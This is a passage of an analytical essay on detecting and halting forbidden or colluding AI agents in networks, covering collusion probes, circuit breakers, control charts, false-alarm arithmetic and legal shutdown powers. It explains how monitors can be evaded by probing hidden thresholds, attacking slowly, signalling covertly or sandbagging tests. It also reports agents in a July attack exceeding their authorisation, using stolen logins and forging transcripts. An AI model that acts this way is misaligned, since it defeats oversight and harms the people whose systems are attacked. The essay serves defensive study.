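The graph also depends on what counts as a line. If 1,200 agents all write to one message board, a map of network connections has 1,200 lines, each from an agent to the board, which is less than 0.2% of the possible lines among 1,201 points. If a monitor instead joined every pair of agents that used the board, the density would be close to 100%, but the same rule would join all the readers of a popular news site. To choose between these maps, the monitor would need to know what the agents wrote.

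### Detecting a change in behaviour

Researchers can study agents by questioning them repeatedly instead of reading their messages. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) describes a method that puts the same questions to a set of agents at different times. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar lists, and uses the lists to place each agent on a map. If an agent's position moves further than random variation between answers would explain, its behaviour has probably changed.

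Bridgeford and Helm tried this on 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. All the agents used the same small model, but each could look up only its own politician's Twitter posts. At 14 points between 2018 and 2024, the researchers questioned the agents, using 100 questions on each of three topics: public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate. They expected the Covid pandemic to change the answers on health but not on sweets.

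That is roughly what happened. For questions about public health, the largest shifts came in the first two years of the pandemic. The pattern was weaker and not statistically reliable for general politics, and it was absent for sweets. The method therefore detected a real event from the agents' answers alone, but a monitor that asked about the wrong subject would have missed it.

In simulations, the test for single agents wrongly reported a change in 5–10% of cases where nothing had changed, against a target of 5%. A separate test for whole groups stayed close to the target and took far less computing. But one round of questioning on one subject took about three hours on an H100 chip. At the same rate, a round for a million agents would take about 30,000 hours, and more if the agents used larger models.

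Bridgeford and Helm point out that their method can't show what caused a change. The owner might have replaced the model, added a tool or updated a database. Pierucci and colleagues describe a similar problem with groups, whose behaviour combines the effects of the platform, the similarity of the models, human intervention and timing. They recommend recreating the situation in a controlled setting and changing one condition at a time. This helps to explain a dangerous pattern but takes longer than raising an alarm.

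The method also requires agents to answer the monitor's questions as they would answer anyone else's. A forbidden agent could give the monitor harmless answers, and one that was forbidden from the start would show no change. The simulated politicians did not work together on anything, so the study is evidence about detecting changes in opinion, not new abilities in a group.

### Coordination that agents hide

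Graphs and questions can both miss agents that coordinate in secret, for example through a private channel or signals hidden in ordinary sentences. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence inside the models. They used probes, small programs that learn to recognise patterns in the numbers a model computes as it writes. They then combined the probe scores for each agent to judge whether any part of the group was colluding.

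They trained the probes on simulated committees, some of which contained agents instructed to steer the decision secretly. They then tested the probes on different tasks, including a game of blackjack in which agents signalled to each other about the cards. The best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 means that every colluding group ranked as more suspicious than every honest one and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the blackjack game, a Claude model that read only the conversation caught 11 of 20 colluding groups, even after seeing examples of the committee data.

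The probes did less well when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one such setting, the probes only partly worked, and reading the conversation would have been nearly useless because agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding runs. Rose and colleagues also found that no single way of combining the scores was best for every task, which makes it hard to choose one in advance.

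In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman gave a reason to doubt the near-perfect scores. In the earlier tests, every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The published probe scored 0.46 at telling these refusers from real colluders, about the same as guessing. A second published detector, which they rebuilt, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

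Judging committees after their votes had also made detection look easier than it was. A rule that only checked which option won votes scored 0.990 after the vote but found nothing before it. Monitors that read the discussion also had little evidence, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued openly for the group's preferred option. The best monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5% of attempts, with false alarms on 1% of innocent discussions.

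The probes did detect signs of the decision to collude. When agents with identical instructions could choose whether to collude, a probe distinguished those that joined from those that refused with a score of 0.73, even with the instruction removed. At the same 1% rate of false alarms, it caught 45% of attempts. In another test, some agents had the goal of colluding trained into their weights and received no instruction. The probes identified those agents with a score of 0.995, although the probes may have detected some other trace of the training.

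These committees had three to eight members. Swinging a vote is misconduct, not a new ability, so the results are evidence about finding hidden coordination, which a dangerous group might need. Probes also require access to a model's internals. If three companies each owned one member of a group, they would have to run compatible probes and share the scores. The owner of a forbidden system would have no reason to take part.

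Auditors could instead judge a group by its results. *Colosseum* (2026) combines agents' conversation logs with regret, a measure of how far an outcome falls short of the best one available. Its test tasks include sharing out software jobs and transferring patients between hospitals. If a few agents consistently did well while the group did badly, an auditor would have a reason to suspect those agents without looking inside any model. But the auditor has to know the best available outcome, which is rarely possible outside a designed task.

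### Automatic halts and how to evade them

Agents can act faster than people can read an alert, so Tomašev and colleagues want some responses to be automatic. They propose circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, which pause trading when prices fall too fast. In an agent market, a circuit breaker might trip when transactions rise suddenly, one group takes an unusual share of the computing power, or agents create new tools unusually quickly. It could first raise fees or limit requests for the agents involved. In a serious case, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone had worked out what happened.

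Some evidence favors this over telling agents how to behave. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which instructions not to collude could fail when agents stood to gain, while outside enforcement while the agents were running reduced harmful coordination. Simple halts already exist. On the platform that *Law at the Speed of AI* describes, the sandbox freezes an agent if its supervisor disconnects.

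Halting a group of agents is harder than halting one. An agent may have passed work to others that continue after it stops, so the operator needs a record of every task the agent delegated. A market that logs all transactions can provide this record. But if a member has rented a server elsewhere, a halt inside the market won't stop what runs on that server.

Agents can also learn to stay just below a limit. If the breaker trips at 1,000 transactions a minute, a group can make 999. Tomašev and colleagues expect this and recommend that operators keep the triggers secret and change them, much as financial auditors don't announce what they will check.

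Keeping the limit secret would not be enough, because a group could find it by testing. It could try 500 transactions a minute, then 750 if nothing happened or 250 if the breaker tripped, halving the range each time. Ten trials would locate a fixed limit below 1,000 to within one transaction. However, each trial that tripped the breaker would halt the group, and verified owners couldn't simply start again under a new name. Changing the limit at random would make old trials much less informative, but honest firms couldn't plan around the rule either, and would sometimes face halts they couldn't foresee.

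Just knowing that a monitor exists can help agents evade it. According to Mohsin and Rahman, Das and colleagues warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. The probe still ranked colluders above honest agents almost as well as before, but it caught fewer colluders at a fixed threshold.

Another response is to stop relying on fixed limits and watch trends, which Tomašev and colleagues also suggest in case a group's ability grows gradually. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested both approaches. They summarised a group's answers as a single number S and raised an alarm at time t if

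|Sₜ − μₜ| > kσₜ

Here μ is the average of S over some earlier period, σ is how much S usually varies, and k sets how sensitive the alarm is. A fixed baseline always uses the same earlier period, while a moving baseline uses the most recent one.

The group's five agents answered 50 questions and learned from one another. The right answers to ten of the questions changed over time. With a fixed baseline, the alarm went off repeatedly because the honest agents were learning. A moving baseline of 200 steps removed most of these false alarms.

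Helm and colleagues then made one agent replace more and more of its answers with a set phrase, until it did so 75% of the time. The moving baseline clearly detected the change when it happened over ten steps, but when it was spread over 800, the group mostly stayed within the limits. The other agents' accuracy also sank gradually during the slow attack and settled at a lower level than after the fast one.

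For example, suppose that S usually varies by 1, the alarm sounds when S differs by 3 from its average over the last 200 steps, and an attacker pushes S up by 0.01 at every step. The average stays only about 1 behind the current value, so the attack seldom sets off the alarm, even though S has risen by 8 after 800 steps. A fixed baseline would have caught that rise easily, but it would also have flagged honest learning of the same size.

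Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, attackers can always evade a moving baseline by going slowly enough, though they can shift the group only by a limited amount. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate honest learning and catch every slow attack. They also suggest running two kinds of alarm together, since an attack schedule that evades one may not evade the other.

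The trade-off is less severe when detecting dangerous capability than when detecting changes in behaviour. An operator could regularly give a group the same test of a dangerous skill and raise an alarm if the result passed a fixed danger level. The alarm would be correct even if the group had passed that level through honest learning. But the test would work only if the group tried its best, and agents that recognised the test could do badly on purpose.

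All of these checks also assume that the monitor can question the agents. On Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and vote with no direct human involvement, an outsider can read what the agents write but can't question them. Helm and colleagues warn that such view-only access may greatly limit what a monitor can detect.

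## False alarms, power to act, and who does the watching

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, if its target is rare enough. Suppose 1,000 out of ten million agents run on forbidden models. A detector that catches 95% of the forbidden agents and wrongly flags 1% of the legal ones would raise 950 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

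If each investigator can check one alarm a day, about 460 investigators would need a year to check the list. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 legal agents. Existing detectors seem far from that. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe that Mohsin and Rahman tested caught 45% of attempts to collude. With that catch rate, the list would contain 450 forbidden agents instead of 950, while the number of legal agents on it would stay the same.

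Figures from real investigations are scarce. Wijk and colleagues, who examined July's attack on Hugging Face, had an AI model search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. Only three to six of its ten hits were genuine, even though it wrongly flagged at most about 0.5% of the transcripts. At that rate, a search covering ten million agents would produce between 30,000 and 54,000 false alarms. Recognising a forbidden model from outside is probably harder than finding a remark in a transcript.

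A weak alarm is still useful for deciding where to look next. Suppose the monitor retests every flagged agent, with the same error rates and with errors that are independent across tests.

| Tests failed | Forbidden agents still on the list | Legal agents still on the list | Share of the list that is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| One | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Two | 903 | 1,000 | 47% |
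| Three | 857 | 10 | 99% |

After three tests the list is almost entirely correct, although 143 forbidden agents have escaped it.

### Watching the same agent many times

Defenders of the claim can argue that ordinary business supplies these extra tests. A forbidden agent that wants to gain from the network has to deal with others again and again. If each dealing that a monitor observes doubles the odds that the agent is forbidden, the odds after n dealings are

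O₀ × 2ⁿ

where O₀ is the odds at the start. From one in ten thousand, 14 dealings bring the odds just past even, and 20 make the monitor 99% sure. An agent that buys and sells services could have 20 dealings in an hour.

But most dealings will look normal, even when the agent is forbidden. Suppose a suspicious sign appears in 2% of forbidden agents' dealings and 1% of legal agents' dealings. Seeing the sign doubles the odds that an agent is forbidden, while not seeing it lowers them slightly. On average, it would take about 2,350 dealings with a forbidden agent, rather than 14, to reach even odds.

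Observations are also seldom independent. A hobbyist's agent that has no ID will lack one in every dealing. A monitor that doubled the odds each time would conclude after 14 dealings that the agent was probably forbidden, although it had learned only one fact. If ρ is the correlation between observations, n of them are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0.1, 14 observations are worth about six. However many the monitor collects, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ, which is ten. Ten doublings bring the odds only to about one to ten, so this monitor would never reach even odds. Observers can share mistakes too. If 14 shops use the same screening program, they will probably all misjudge the same agent.

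The owner of a forbidden agent could also interfere with the count by using an approved model for routine dealings and saving the forbidden one for the few decisions that need it, or by renaming the agent after every ten dealings. If the agent deals with 14 different companies, each company sees only enough to double the odds that the agent is forbidden, from one in ten thousand to two in ten thousand. Somebody has to combine the companies' records to get strong evidence.

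### Whether AI systems would report one another

People can't read the records of ten million agents, so other AI systems would have to do much of the watching, as Brin expects. Those systems would have to report what they found rather than ignore it or join in.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts part of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for very capable and selfish systems. Systems collude more easily when they are few, alike, and free to communicate, and when they deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do. Collusion is also easier if it can survive a few defectors. Designers can reverse each of these conditions. They can have several different systems propose answers, have others with opposing aims look for faults, and limit the channels through which information flows. One honest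 critic may then be enough to expose collusion among the rest.

Variety among the watchers matters because copies tend to fail together. If 50 different watchers each have an independent 10% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that nobody reports it is about 0.5%. If the watchers are copies that all decide the same way, that chance is 90%.

Drexler's argument is about question-answering systems that someone has deliberately kept apart. Agents in an open network can communicate freely and deal with one another repeatedly, and many run the same popular model. His argument therefore supports building a panel of separate watchers more than relying on whichever agents happen to be present.

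Yudkowsky doubts that even a careful design would stop AI systems from cooperating with each other. He replied to Drexler that if twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it is presumptuous to think that people can make them betray one another. Such systems might predict each other well enough to cooperate on condition that the others do. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach takes something like a theorem, not general remarks about clever entities. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He accepted that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asked how those systems would protect the world from the stronger ones that would soon follow. Drexler replied that the weaker systems could help to design and test defences in time.

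*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* challenges the reliance on a variety of watchers. It argues that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so superintelligent systems with different goals would adopt the same ones and could predict one another. If so, watchers from different developers might be less independent than they seem.

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* takes its model from the US Constitution, which gives each institution limited powers and sets institutions against one another, avoiding the need to find a perfect ruler. The institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, wants AI systems to check each other in a similar way, with no single system large compared with the rest.

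Constitutional checks work partly because politicians find it hard to collude, but AI systems may find it easier. Foresight Institute itself describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. It was allowed to talk about the weather, and when someone asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. People missed the hint, but another AI understood it and changed its investment advice.

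*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* adds that AI systems could keep strict rules among themselves and still leave people out. They might inspect each other's minds for honesty or jointly build a third AI that they all trusted, and people could do neither. An AI that cheated people also wouldn't necessarily damage its reputation with other AIs, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen isn't considered a thief.

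Yudkowsky's objection and the rule-of-law objection concern AI far beyond human ability. Exposing one illegal agent is a smaller task, and the watchers might be ordinary models that can't coordinate in such elaborate ways. But agents can also fail to report for much simpler reasons.

### What agents did when they saw an attack

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, though one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

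Agents did sometimes restrain one another. One agent had found email login details and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the other agents on the message board to approve or veto the plan. One vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan.

Only three to six of them are known to have considered alerting a human, and none did. According to the AI model that analysed the transcripts, some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and some saw no user they could tell. Others raised their concerns on the message board and treated it as the authority.

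Two of Drexler's conditions favoured exposure: the group was large, and one report to the right person might have ended the attack. But nearly all the agents ran the same model, and they could communicate freely and watch one another. On this evidence, a group's size does little to make exposure more likely when its agents are so alike.

The events of July did not test agents whose job was to watch. A developer could give agents an easy way to reach a person, train them to use it, and measure how often they use it. Until someone has done that, it is unsafe to assume that agents who notice an illegal AI will tell anyone.

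### Investigating AI with AI

The transcripts from July often ran to millions of tokens each, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. They say the work would have been "completely infeasible" in their six days without AI.

The model made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have. It once missed a large amount of data, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

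Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage this investigation, but he expects future investigators probably won't be able to say the same.

Some of the records were also false, because agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. A monitor that relies on logs therefore needs them to come from a system that the agent can't reach.

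The investigation cost about $300 in credits per transcript. At that price, following up 100,000 false alarms would cost about $30 million. A government could afford this, and most records would be shorter and cheaper to read. But the figure doesn't include the cost of paying people to check the model's conclusions.

An investigator could reduce the risk of shared blind spots by using a different company's model. The developer would then have to let a rival's model read its confidential records, or allow an inspector to run one on its premises. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's help even to use OpenAI's own model, because safeguards against hacking at first interfered with their analysis. Without the developer's consent, an investigator would have had neither the transcripts nor a suitable tool to read them.

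### Who can demand records or stop an agent

The people who run the servers can act fastest. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked the agents out and contacted the cloud company Modal to have them removed from a customer's workspace they had hijacked. Neither company needed a court order. But the attack was already fading, because many of the agents had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why they stopped.

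Governments have less direct control. The European Commission can already keep a model off its market, but the United States has no comprehensive federal law governing AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

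The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to stay able to shut down their AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

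The act would do little against a hidden system. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would not cover a secret project with no customers. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, which is how the attack on Hugging Face began. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, but the agents in July took over several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so a report on the fifteenth day would mainly help prevent the next attack.

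In November, a California state agency recommended a faster process. Officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it, and a court would review the order afterwards. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift it once the danger had passed. But the recommendations are not binding, and the state has no such power today, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau and colleagues say that states may move faster than Congress, where the incoming Democratic majorities have promised oversight of AI but have not settled its form.

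A forbidden agent may also run on a server abroad. A government can pressure companies that do business in its territory, but otherwise it usually needs help from the country where the server is. Requests for that help can take months, and a state that runs the forbidden system will refuse.

Any power to halt agents also has to allow for false alarms. If P is the chance that a flagged agent is forbidden, stopping it does more good than harm on average only if

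H / W > (1 − P) / P

where H is the harm that stopping a forbidden agent prevents and W is the harm of wrongly stopping a legal one. After one alarm from the detector described above, H must be more than 105 times W. A ten-minute pause for a shopping agent might meet that condition, but shutting down an agent that orders a hospital's medicines might not. If a second, independent test also flags the agent, H needs to be only slightly larger than W. An official could therefore slow an agent down or ask for its records after one alarm, and wait for better evidence before stopping it for longer.

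### Privacy, capture and control of the monitor

To combine observations from many companies, someone has to collect a record of what agents do. Those agents book medical appointments, pay bills and negotiate for their owners, so the record would reveal a great deal about people who have broken no rules.

Companies could share less than their full records. Each doubling of the odds adds one to their base-2 logarithm, so the companies could add up their scores without showing each other the dealings behind them. Foresight Institute describes ways to compute on encrypted data without revealing each party's input, though it says these are still too expensive for large-scale use in AI. Adding scores takes far less computing than training or testing a model this way. But the companies would still need to know that they were scoring the same agent, and an ID that lets the monitor link an agent's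 dealings could also be used to track its owner.

A monitor may also come to serve the companies it watches. Wijk and colleagues were unpaid, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. California's recommendations would give licensed private inspectors enough access to test models and require them to send the state unredacted findings.

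Large developers might also shape the rules to exclude competitors. If the monitor treats every unregistered agent as suspicious, companies with lawyers will register theirs, and most false alarms will involve agents run by hobbyists and small firms.

A central monitor that could stop any agent would have a dangerous capability. Once agents help to run hospitals and power stations, anyone who controls the monitor, or steals its login details, could shut down all of those agents. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a more distant danger, arguing that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue fixed values for millions of years. This claim is only about what could be built, but it is still a reason not to give an automated monitor powers that nobody can take back.

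Other countries might not accept such a monitor either. Foresight Institute warns that a state has a reason to attack first if it believes, even mistakenly, that a rival will soon dominate the world through AI. A worldwide monitor under one country's control could provoke the same fear.

These are good arguments for dividing the work among many watchers. But separate watchers can each hold part of the evidence without understanding it, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July, and each may assume someone else will act. A central body can combine the evidence and has a clear duty to respond.

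Separating the tasks is one way to get some of both. A first test could use only limited information, such as an agent's ID and how often it deals with others. With the error rates used above, it would clear about 99% of agents without anyone reading their messages. A different organisation could then test the rest by a different method, leaving about 1,900 agents, nearly half of them forbidden. Investigators would need a court's permission to read those agents' logs, and a separate authority would decide whether to stop the agents. Because this takes time, the companies that run agents and servers would keep the power to pause them immediately.

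The numbers depend on the two tests making different mistakes, which nobody has shown for real detectors. Everyone whose agent used the network would also lose some privacy, but a developer could keep its privacy and stay off the list by running a forbidden system offline.
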